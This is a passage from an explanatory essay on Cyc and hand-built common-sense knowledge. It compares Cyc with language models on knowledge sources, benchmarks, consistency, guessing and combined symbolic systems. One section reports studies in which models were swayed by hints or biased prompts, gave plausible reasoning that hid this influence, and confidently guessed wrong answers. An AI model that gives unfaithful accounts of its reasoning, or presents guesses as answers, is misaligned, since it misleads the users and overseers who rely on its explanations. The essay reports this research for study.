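In 1995 Lenat reported that a person-century of work had produced a million hand-written assertions, which comes to 12 minutes each. The next 29 million took 1,900 person-years, or just under 8 minutes each. Cyc's builders became about 50% faster, but Lenat's theory implied a much larger gain, because each new fact should have been easier to add when Cyc already contained many related ones.

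Liu's essay also cites an estimate by Lenat's team of about 80 minutes per rule, including the time to draw out the knowledge and to test and debug the rule. At that rate, 30 million rules would have taken 20,000 person-years, ten times the reported total. The estimate and the reported total can both be right if most assertions are simple. If one assertion in twenty is a rule that takes 80 minutes and the rest take 4 minutes each, the average is 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 4, or 7.8 minutes, close to the 8 minutes implied by the reported total.

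The public edition fits this explanation. According to Davis, the last version of OpenCyc, from 2012, had about 239,000 concepts and 2 million facts, most of which only placed things in categories. Writing "surgeons are doctors" takes much less thought than writing a rule about why people smile. ResearchCyc, with 5 million facts, was the largest edition that outside researchers could license, so they could inspect less than a quarter of the assertions Cyc had in 2016.

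The number of assertions in Cyc is a poor measure of how much it knows. One general rule about occupations took the place of almost a million separate assertions, so a well-organized store needs fewer of them. A large store can also have basic gaps. In Cox's test, ResearchCyc's lexicon had no template for shooting a person.

### Volunteers, crowd workers and web pages

Other groups tried to gather common-sense knowledge more cheaply. Open Mind Common Sense, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened to the public in 2000, let anyone enter everyday facts in English. It collected about 450,000 statements in two years. People who checked a sample judged about three-quarters of it to be largely true.

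The researchers turned these sentences into ConceptNet, a network of phrases joined by labeled links, such as "a net is used for catching fish." By 2017 it had about 21 million links. Many came from other sources, including Wiktionary, WordNet and OpenCyc, so ConceptNet includes some knowledge that Lenat's staff wrote for Cyc.

ConceptNet is easy to build partly because it leaves ambiguity unresolved. Its basic entries are words and phrases, while Cyc has a separate name for each concept. A link about ink and a link about pigs can therefore both lead to "pen". A program that uses these links to choose the sense of "pen" must first work out which sense each link is about. ConceptNet's links also cannot express the difference between "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother", but CycL can.

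ATOMIC, from 2019, covers the causes and effects of everyday events. Maarten Sap and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI paid crowd workers, people who do small tasks online, to answer questions about roughly 24,000 events. For the event "X pays Y a compliment," for example, workers wrote why X might do so, how Y would feel and what Y might do next, such as return the compliment. The questions covered nine kinds of cause and effect, and the workers supplied about 877,000 answers.

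Many of these answers are the kind of knowledge that connects Napoleon's death to Wellington's feelings, but they are short pieces of English, so someone would have to translate them into CycL before Cyc's inference engine could use them.

In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2022), Peter West and colleagues replaced the crowd workers with a language model. They had GPT-3 write millions of statements in the style of ATOMIC, then used a second model, trained on people's judgments, to remove the doubtful ones. People accepted 96.4% of the 2.5 million statements that passed the strictest filter, compared with 86.8% of the statements in a later edition of ATOMIC that relied on crowd workers.

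GPT-3 learned from text and could state everyday facts that people recognized as true, which is strong evidence against Lenat's claim that statistics over text cannot supply common sense. But the filter depended on human labels, and a model may write a true statement in one context and contradict it in another.

In the mid-2000s, Cycorp also tried to gather knowledge from the web by having Cyc search for missing facts, such as the founder of an organization. Cyc turned each gap into a search phrase like "was founded by", sent it to Google and translated the results into CycL. It then discarded any result that contradicted the knowledge base and ran a second search to check the rest. Panton and colleagues reported that about half of the resulting sentences were correct.

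In 2009 Samuel Sarjant, Catherine Legg and colleagues automatically added about 35,000 concepts from Wikipedia to ResearchCyc. They entered the new assertions one at a time, and Cyc rejected those that contradicted its existing assertions, with the help of its rules about which categories cannot overlap. But this method catches only errors that conflict with something already in Cyc. If a web page lists the wrong city as someone's birthplace, the statement still has the right form and may not contradict anything there.

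### What text leaves out

People tend to leave obvious things out of their writing and mention unusual ones. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme named this problem reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). They found that "murdered" appeared several times as often as "blinked" in a large collection of web text. A program that used these counts to estimate how often events happen would rank murder as more common than blinking.

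One problem with reporting bias is that obvious facts are missing from text, as Lenat argued about the white space in documents. But text can still imply them. In *Verb Physics* (2017), Maxwell Forbes and Yejin Choi pointed out that nobody writes "My house is bigger than me", although "Tyler entered his house" implies that the house is bigger than Tyler. Their program learned what verbs imply about size and which objects are bigger, and used each to improve the other. For example, if people are bigger than the balls and keys they throw, then throwing something probably implies being bigger than it, so other things people throw are probably smaller than a person.

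Word vectors contain such evidence too. Gabriel Grand and colleagues (2022) took fixed vectors, which a program had computed from text, and subtracted the vectors for words meaning "small" from those for words meaning "large". The result is a direction, d, that runs from small to large. The position of any other word along it is:

position = (first number of the word × first number of d) + (second × second) + …

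In an invented example, the vector d is (2, −1), "elephant" is (3, 1) and "mouse" is (1, 3). The elephant's position is 6 − 1 = 5 and the mouse's is 2 − 3 = −1, so the elephant ranks as larger. Grand and colleagues found that such orderings often matched people's ratings of properties including size and danger.

Text also distorts how common things are. Writers often mention black sheep, although most sheep are white. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020), Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi found that language models judged common but rarely mentioned actions better than word counts did, but they also overestimated very rare events, which made part of the bias worse.

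Cory Paik and colleagues (2021) tested this with color. They asked people about the usual colors of 521 common objects, then compared the answers with the colors in text and the colors that language models predicted. The predictions were closer to the text than to people's answers. Models that had also learned from images did better.

All these experiments used models from 2021 or earlier. Leading models have since learned from far more text, and many also learn from images and people's corrections. Their good results on everyday questions are therefore no longer a clean test of what text alone can teach. The earlier results on pronouns are a cleaner test, because GPT-2 and RoBERTa learned from text without any images.

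A language model's training text probably includes some common sense that people wrote down on purpose. Children's books explain obvious things, and both the Open Mind Common Sense sentences and the OpenCyc files were on the public web.

### The cost of learning from text

Language models need a great deal of text to learn from. GPT-3 processed about 300 billion tokens in training, or roughly 225 billion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 5,000 years to read them. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, which would take about 250,000 years to read at the same rate. Children learn that boxes fit in playpens from far less language, helped by seeing and handling boxes.

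Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million hours of graphics processor time. At an assumed price of two dollars an hour, that is $62 million, less than a third of Liu's figure for Cyc. This estimate excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of writing the training text, which millions of people wrote for other reasons. The largest models have since become more expensive.

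Learning knowledge from text is also easier to scale up than writing it by hand. Engineers divided Llama's training among about 16,000 processors, whereas Cycorp's output fell when it added people. Engineers can therefore give a language model more knowledge by using more text and more chips, as long as there is more text to use.

Cyc is easier to correct than a language model. A staff member can find a wrong assertion, see where it came from and change it. A language model has no single entry for a fact, because what it has learned is spread over billions of numbers. Researchers can edit individual facts in a model, but the change often doesn't carry over to related facts. Engineers usually retrain the model instead, or supply the right information along with the user's question.

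### Arguments over whether Cyc failed

Critics were asking how to test Cyc long before today's language models. In 1993 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published several reviews of a 1990 book about the project by Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha. One of them, *Book Review* (Elkan and Greiner, 1993), discussed how to check the claims about Cyc's performance.

Guha and Lenat replied in the same issue. They argued that Cyc's most promising short-term uses were "mundane" ones, such as making spreadsheets smarter and giving people better access to different databases, rather than traditional AI problems. This was a reasonable defense of Cyc as a product, but it offered no test of whether Cyc had common sense, because a database tool can be useful without it.

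The jacket of Lenat and Guha's 1990 book on Cyc jokingly credited them with the second edition of *The Ontological Engineers Handbook*, dated 1997. They explained that the publisher had added this without telling them, but agreed that such a handbook was "exactly what's wanted". Davis noted in 2016 that not even a first edition had appeared, and that the 1990 book was still the last extensive description of Cyc.

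Davis thought that Cyc would be difficult to evaluate even with Cycorp's help. Checking a sample of its assertions for accuracy would be easy but would reveal little, because people wrote them by hand and nearly all should be true. It would be more useful to measure the share of common sense that Cyc covers, but nobody knows how much there is to cover. Cyc also has no single task, such as translation, on which outsiders could score it.

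Davis reported that most AI researchers regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure", and that few outside Cycorp used it. Researchers who needed knowledge about the world turned to Wikipedia, WordNet or ConceptNet. He wanted Cycorp to publish evidence so that researchers could find out whether they were neglecting something valuable. Cyc's customers had paid for it for 30 years, which suggested that they were satisfied, but he could not tell what their satisfaction meant without knowing how they used Cyc.

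Liu concluded in 2025 that Cyc had failed and that secrecy had made matters worse. Liu's argument is strongest on Lenat's forecasts, because anyone can check whether they came true on time. It is weaker on Cyc's abilities, because secrecy would hide successes as well as failures. Liu found no evidence of general intelligence, but few outsiders had been able to look for it.

Cyc's record does not settle whether hand-written logic can work in general. Guha and Lenat wrote that a failure might indicate whether the symbolic approach, in which programs reason with explicit statements, was flawed. Copeland (1997), in *CYC*, replied that the project might simply collapse under the difficulty of the task, "leaving us little the wiser" about its assumptions. The slow growth fits this warning, because it shows only that one company could not write down enough common sense in four decades for Cyc to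 learn the rest by reading. It does not show what a complete store could have done.

After Lenat's death in 2023, Marcus defended Cyc as "a ground-breaking, clarion experiment that never fully gelled", neither a success nor a failure. He pointed out that the company was still in business after almost 40 years, which was true of very few AI companies. He conceded that Cyc was unwieldy, that its secrecy was its biggest problem for academic researchers, and that others would need to find a different path to common sense.

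Marcus quoted an email from Ken Forbus, the Northwestern University researcher who had used ResearchCyc's concepts as word senses. Forbus called Cyc the first demonstration that symbolic methods could scale up to "capture significant portions of commonsense". Companies now have knowledge bases with billions of facts, but Forbus considered Cyc's the most expressive. His group had used Cyc's concepts for decades, so Cyc had some lasting influence outside the company.

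Both men knew the project well and sympathized with its aims. Forbus's point about expressiveness is about what CycL can state. Cyc could have the most expressive language and still lack ordinary facts, as Cox found, or fail to find an answer in time.

Lenat's aim has more support than his method. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agreed "wholeheartedly" that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge of the world, but saw how to encode and use it as an open question. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, argue that a comprehensive knowledge resource like Cyc is still a goal, despite the resources that already exist, and propose that a community of researchers build a new one. The paper's 32 authors include Forbus, Leora Morgenstern, who helped to design the Winograd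 Schema Challenge, and Michael Witbrock, who worked at Cycorp for years.

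## Drawing conclusions, and systems that combine both methods

A reader who learns that Romeo kills himself also knows that Romeo dies, although that is a separate statement. Understanding a sentence includes drawing conclusions like this one. A reader should also reach the same conclusion when the sentence is worded differently, be able to explain that conclusion, and notice when the text doesn't answer a question. Cyc does some of this by reasoning from assertions, and language models sometimes do it as they produce text.

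### What Lenat and Marcus asked for

Lenat and Marcus listed 16 abilities that a general AI would need before people could trust it in work where mistakes are expensive. Five of them are about drawing conclusions:

- deducing what follows from facts, for example that Andorra has borders because it is a country, and recognizing when two statements contradict each other
- finding the best explanation for an observation, like a janitor who sees chairs that look like last night's and assumes they are the same ones
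- revising earlier conclusions when new information arrives, and sometimes warning people who relied on them
- explaining an answer, so that someone who keeps asking "why?" reaches more and more basic facts, each with its source
- knowing the limits of its own knowledge, so that it does not present a wild guess as confidently as a well-supported answer

The chatbots of 2023 fell short on all of these. ChatGPT told Lenat and Marcus that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during it. It also gave wrong answers when they asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe, and whether skateboard wheels would work as well if they weren't round. Lenat and Marcus pointed out that a web search about cats and breathing returns millions of pages, but none that answers whether people believe cats can breathe, because everyone knows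 the answer.

Leading chatbots now answer questions like these easily, and progress was faster than many researchers expected. Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested a model with 280 billion adjustable numbers on four sets of everyday questions. From the trend in smaller models, they estimated that reaching human level on three of the four sets would take at least 100 trillion adjustable numbers, which was infeasible. Krause and Stolzenburg (2024), in *From Data to Commonsense Reasoning*, found that Llama 3, with only 70 billion, averaged about 90% on eleven such tests. They used just 30 questions from each test, and Llama 3 had also been trained to follow instructions, so the result doesn't refute the estimate about size alone, but it does show that making models larger was not the only way to improve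 them.

Cyc can list the steps in each of its arguments, along with their sources, as in the example of the smiling parent. Templates turn the list into English that Lenat and Marcus call "somewhat stilted but readable". The listed steps are the ones that produced the answer, so a reader who disagrees with it can find the assertion responsible.

### Everyday questions with a catch

Language models today make mistakes on different questions. Early in 2026, someone asked four AI assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that all four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

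Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 questions with a similar catch. In these, the plan is impossible, and the numbers in the question distract from this. One person wants to carry water in a slotted spoon, another wants to use a lighter 50 meters underwater, and a third wants to buy umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. A model passes if it identifies the problem and doesn't offer a plan anyway. The table gives results for five of the twelve models:

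| Model | Identified the problem and declined | Identified it but went along | Never raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% | 51.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% | 59.0% |

In the remaining cases, the model usually raised the problem only after starting on the calculation.

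These rates don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept the questions that a strong model got wrong and rewrote the ones it got right to hide the catch better. More importantly, models that had mentioned the problem and gone along anyway could often state the relevant fact when the researchers later asked about it without the surrounding task. In those cases, the models had the knowledge but did not apply it. Bar-Hillel raised this difficulty of picking out the facts that matter in 1959.

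Small changes in the instructions can decide whether a model applies what it knows. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering the car-wash question. It answered correctly in all 100 attempts. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt from a commercial product, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 attempts with one version of that prompt and 6 of 20 with another. With the second version, seven answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of them recommended driving.

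A language model's answers also vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) asked eight models 100 brainteasers ten times each. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate, at 80.3% when it reasoned at length first. Even the best models scored 6 to 16 points lower on consistency across the ten attempts than on accuracy.

### Rewording the question

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested whether models give matching answers to logically equivalent questions. They wrote 350 basic questions and four variations of each. One question gives the rule that if it is raining then the ground is wet, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. A variation replaces the rule with its contrapositive, the equivalent statement that if the ground is not wet then it is not raining. Others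 add a double negative, use the passive voice, or ask the opposite question, which changes the right answer from yes to no. A model counts as consistent on a question only if it gets all five versions right.

| Model | Basic questions right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning at length | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning at length | 92.9% | 86.6% |
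| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Some drop is inevitable, because the model must get five answers right instead of one. If GPT-5.4-mini were right 98.9% of the time on every version and its errors were independent, it would get all five right about 95% of the time (0.989⁵). It actually did so 60.3% of the time, so the variations themselves caused most of the drop. The contrapositive and the double negative lowered accuracy the most, and the passive voice lowered it only a little.

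Reasoning at length helped GPT-5.4 with stacked negatives but hurt its performance on questions about "all" and "some". It answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times on those 250 questions, and every one of those answers was wrong according to the answer key. Some of them may have been defensible. In modern logic, "all unicorns are white" can be true when no unicorns exist, so it doesn't imply that some unicorns are white.

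Gu and Chen built their questions from templates and did not measure how well people do on them. Many people would hesitate over "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" The test covers strict rules, but most common sense consists of rules with exceptions, and the contrapositive of such a rule can be absurd. By default, a person is not a surgeon, but it doesn't follow that a surgeon is not a person.

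Cyc would avoid some of these contradictions, because two English questions that the parser turns into the same CycL formula must get the same answer. But the parser might turn them into different formulas, and the engine could find an argument for one version of a statement but miss it for another.

Researchers see the same weakness in ordinary tests. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that paraphrasing the questions lowered models' scores significantly but left their ranking much the same. Consistency alone is not enough, since weaker models often gave the same wrong answer to every version. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, now checks consistency in one of its indexes by measuring whether a model's decision stays the same when testers reorder or reword the options, or negate the question.

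### Guessing

A system should decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Artificial Analysis tests models for this with difficult factual questions on many subjects, adding points for right answers, subtracting points for wrong ones, and giving no penalty for declining. Most tests give a wrong answer and a blank the same score, and Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that this teaches models to guess.

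The firm also reports what it calls the hallucination rate:

rate = wrong answers ÷ (questions − right answers)

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two strongest models in its general ranking that November, gave a wrong answer 59% of the time when it lacked the right one. The rate for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol was 55%.

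The rate is easy to misread because it covers only the questions a model doesn't get right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A gets 60 of 100 questions right and answers 59% of the other 40 wrongly, while model B gets 20 right and answers 30% of the other 80 wrongly. Each gives about 24 wrong answers, but 71% of A's answers are right, compared with 45% of B's. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate, 1%, in one listing in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*.

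Progress over time is also hard to judge. When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models gave right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained in October that it had changed the questions before reporting 59% for the newer Astra, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that the model got worse.

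Cyc has a simpler safeguard. If it finds no argument for or against a statement, it gives no answer, unless a rule lets it draw a conclusion from missing facts, as the rule about occupations does.

### Whether written reasoning explains the answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and any chatbot will explain an answer on request. When Krause and Stolzenburg surveyed people about GPT-3.5's explanations, 66% rated them good or excellent. But Krause and Stolzenburg also found that its explanations for medical exam questions were always plausible and detailed, even though 40% of the answers were wrong. An explanation can be good in the sense that people find it clear, but it may have little to do with how the model arrived at its answer.

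To test that, researchers add something to the prompt that influences the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in two ways in 2023. In one test, the right answer to every sample question was option A, and the models then chose A more often on new questions. In the other, the prompt suggested a particular answer, and the models' accuracy fell by as much as 36 points. The models justified their wrong answers with plausible arguments, and only one of the 426 explanations the team checked mentioned the influence.

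Models that reason at length before answering draw conclusions better, but still not reliably. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a note that a professor favored a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

A model's written reasoning is therefore an unreliable account of how it reached its answer, but the model can still use the text to work something out, because later words depend on earlier ones. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2025 that this use of text matters most on hard problems. They changed earlier experiments so that a model could exploit a hint only after several steps of calculation, and the model then wrote those steps down. When a problem is easy enough to solve without writing, the text may only justify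 the answer, and a reader can't tell from the text alone whether the model used it to reach that answer.

### Combining statistics with Cyc

Lenat and Marcus wanted to combine the two kinds of system, and one of their ideas was to use each to check the other. A language model's claim would be suspect if no logical argument supported it, and a conclusion from Cyc would be suspect if hardly anything like it appeared in human writing.

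Cycorp had already tried something similar with the Cleveland Clinic. Databases of patients' genomes and diseases contained many correlations between mutations and illnesses, most of them probably accidental. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each correlation. For example, a mutation might lie next to a gene whose protein sets off reactions that eventually weaken the bones. Such a chain also predicted other effects, such as slightly raised levels of vitamin D, which researchers could look for in the patients' records. Lenat and Marcus wrote that starting from a correlation was far faster than asking Cyc to propose chains without one, but they gave no figures.

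### Training a model on hand-built facts

The most direct combination is to train a language model on knowledge that people wrote down. In 2019 Antoine Bosselut and colleagues did this with COMET, which learned from ATOMIC and ConceptNet. Given an event, even one in neither collection, COMET writes likely causes and effects in the same style. People accepted up to 77.5% of its top suggestions in the style of ATOMIC and 91.7% in the style of ConceptNet.

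In 2021 Jena Hwang and colleagues trained a version of COMET on an enlarged ATOMIC. People accepted its statements about 12 percentage points more often than GPT-3's, although GPT-3 was more than 430 times as large. But COMET has nothing to check its output against. If one in five of its statements is wrong, a program that relies on them can't identify which, whereas Cyc can at least reject a statement that contradicts one of its assertions.

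Such training can also make a model look more capable than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Unicorn, which had trained on six collections of common-sense questions, beat their own model by more than ten points on all four tests, though Unicorn had 11 billion adjustable numbers and theirs had 280 billion. But all four tests came from those collections, so Unicorn had already seen thousands of questions in the same style.

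### Looking facts up

Another approach gives the model facts when it needs them, without changing the model itself. A search program finds relevant passages or database entries and puts them in the prompt with the question. In 2020 Patrick Lewis and colleagues showed that a fairly small model with access to Wikipedia answered 44.5% of a set of real search questions correctly, compared with 36.6% for a much larger model that used only what it had learned in training. People can also update the collection of facts without retraining the model.

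Retrieval helps much less when the difficulty is in the reasoning. Toroghi and colleagues wrote 15,000 "why" questions, such as why the gymnast An Chang-ok could not have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. One acceptable answer is that An was born in 2003, long after Choi took office in 1979. Wikidata, a free database, contains all the facts needed to answer the questions. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, answered about 68% correctly.

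They then tried a method in which GPT-5.1 drafts an answer, a program checks the claims against Wikidata, and the model corrects the draft. On questions about well-known people and things, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 62.3%. On questions about obscure ones, where a database should help most, it fell from 57.1% to 56.2%. Wikidata, a database of facts about individuals, lists birth dates but not the rule that nobody can vote before they are born. Cyc's staff wrote down rules of that kind.

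### Translating text into logic

A language model can also translate the text into logical formulas, and a theorem prover can then derive what follows from them. The conclusion is certain to follow from the formulas, and anyone can inspect the steps.

In 2023 Theo Olausson and colleagues tested a system of this kind called LINC. It has a model translate each problem several times, runs a theorem prover on every translation, and takes the most common result. With GPT-4 as the translator, LINC scored 26 points higher than GPT-4 reasoning in English on a set of computer-generated puzzles. On FOLIO, a collection of problems in more natural English, it did no better.

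The main reason is that translating premises into logic can leave out common-sense facts. Suppose the premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read *Walden*. A reader concludes that Harry gained knowledge, but the theorem prover can't, because no formula states that Harry is a person or that *Walden* is a book. A language model fills in these facts when it reasons in English, but it may omit them when it translates the premises into formulas. A hand-built store like Cyc's could in principle supply them.

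Translation also fails when the target language doesn't suit the question. Toroghi and colleagues tried a method that turns each "why" question into a database query, and only 18% to 20% of its answers were right. Translation was also a problem in the Winograd tests, where a logic program did well with translations made by people and poorly with automatic ones.

Lenat and Marcus had GPT-3 write CycL for a question about whether someone touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The result "at first glance amazed the Cyc team", but it made the date touch the object, and nothing in it stood for the person. Argument constraints are good at catching such errors, since a date can't touch anything. Lenat and Marcus suggested that Cyc could repair rough translations like this one more easily than it could translate English alone. They also saw that a model could be trained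 by translating Cyc's assertions back into CycL after Cyc had turned them into English, because its output could be compared with the originals.

### Letting models draft the knowledge

Language models could also do some of the knowledge entry that Cycorp gave its staff. According to Chaudhri and colleagues, a model can supply knowledge it learned from text, interview an expert and record the answers, or help people who don't know the notation contribute to a large knowledge base.

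The best measured gain still comes from West's experiment with GPT-3, in which filtered machine-written statements were approved more often than crowd workers' statements. Toroghi and colleagues used a similar method to write their questions. They showed GPT-5.1 some everyday rules that people had written and asked for more. One of the rules it wrote was that a person needs no visa to attend an event in a country that grants short visa-free stays to visitors from that person's country. Two people then independently checked every rule, and the team kept only those that both judged valid.

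Drafting an ontology is harder than drafting single statements because the statements have to work together. Suppose a model writes that whatever founds something is a person and, hundreds of lines later, that whatever founds something is an organization. Each sounds reasonable, but a system like Cyc applies both constraints at once, so anything that founded a company would have to be both a person and an organization. People therefore still have to review the drafts, and Chaudhri and colleagues consider human oversight indispensable. The drafts save little time if reviewing them takes as long as writing the ontology by hand.

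### Proofs that a computer checks

Combining language models with logic works best in mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at its core checks that every step is valid, so nobody has to trust the person or the model that wrote the proof.

In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a language model with a search for proofs, solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five of the more than 600 contestants had solved. Lean, which checks the proofs, also helps in training, because AlphaProof can try millions of proofs and learn from those that Lean accepts. Other AI systems have since written Lean proofs of new research results.

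Lean can't check that a statement means what its author intended. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. If a model translates the familiar rule a − b + b = a into Lean using natural numbers, the result is false, because 2 − 3 + 3 = 3. People translated AlphaProof's contest problems by hand.

In 2025 Azim Ospanov and colleagues measured how much this matters on miniF2F, a popular set of contest problems. Researchers had reported 97% accuracy for programs that translate problems into Lean and 69% for programs that prove them. At those rates, about 67% of problems would be expected to come out right from start to finish, but only about 36% did. In more than half of the problems, the Lean version did not match the English. After the team corrected these, start-to-finish accuracy rose to 70%.

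Lean's success depends partly on a hand-built store of knowledge. Hundreds of volunteers have written its main library, mathlib, which contains more than 200,000 theorems that new proofs can use. Mathematicians can build such a library because their theorems have no exceptions and their definitions are exact, while everyday concepts such as a pen or a reason to smile have no equally exact definitions.

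### A new shared knowledge resource

Chaudhri and colleagues want to build something comparable for general knowledge. Their 2025 proposal came out of a workshop at an AI conference, where more than 50 researchers discussed what should succeed Cyc. They blamed Cyc's limited influence on its restrictive licensing.

They therefore agreed that the new resource should be free for anyone to use and modify, and that a nonprofit foundation with members from universities and companies should run it. The plan follows the example of Hugging Face, a website where programmers download ready-made language models. An engineer who needed knowledge about kitchen equipment, for example, could install it with a single command. Each piece of knowledge would come with its source and the context in which it holds, much like an assertion in one of Cyc's microtheories.

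Contributors could write rules, probabilities or even unambiguous English instead of using a single language like CycL, as long as people could examine and verify the result. This would make it easier to contribute, but modules in different notations might not work together, a problem Cyc doesn't have. Chaudhri and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no easy way to translate knowledge from one notation to another.

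Ambiguity is also still on their list of unsolved problems. A bottle contains wine and wine contains alcohol, but "contains" means something different in each case. People can tell from context which meaning is intended, but the theories researchers have written for basic notions such as containment include no way to do this.

The proposal does not estimate the cost or the number of contributors, which Lenat got wrong for Cyc. It may also lack people to do the work. Chaudhri and colleagues report that universities are hiring fewer specialists in knowledge representation, and that nobody plans to replace those who retire. They are more confident that the work is needed, and cite a survey in which 61.8% of AI researchers thought that at least half of the techniques required for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. That forecast dates from early 2025, and language models have improved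 a great deal since.

Chaudhri and colleagues described Cyc as a continuing project in September 2025, two years after its founder, Lenat, died. They suggested that the new foundation could work with Cyc on tests that grade the steps of a system's reasoning as well as its final answer.
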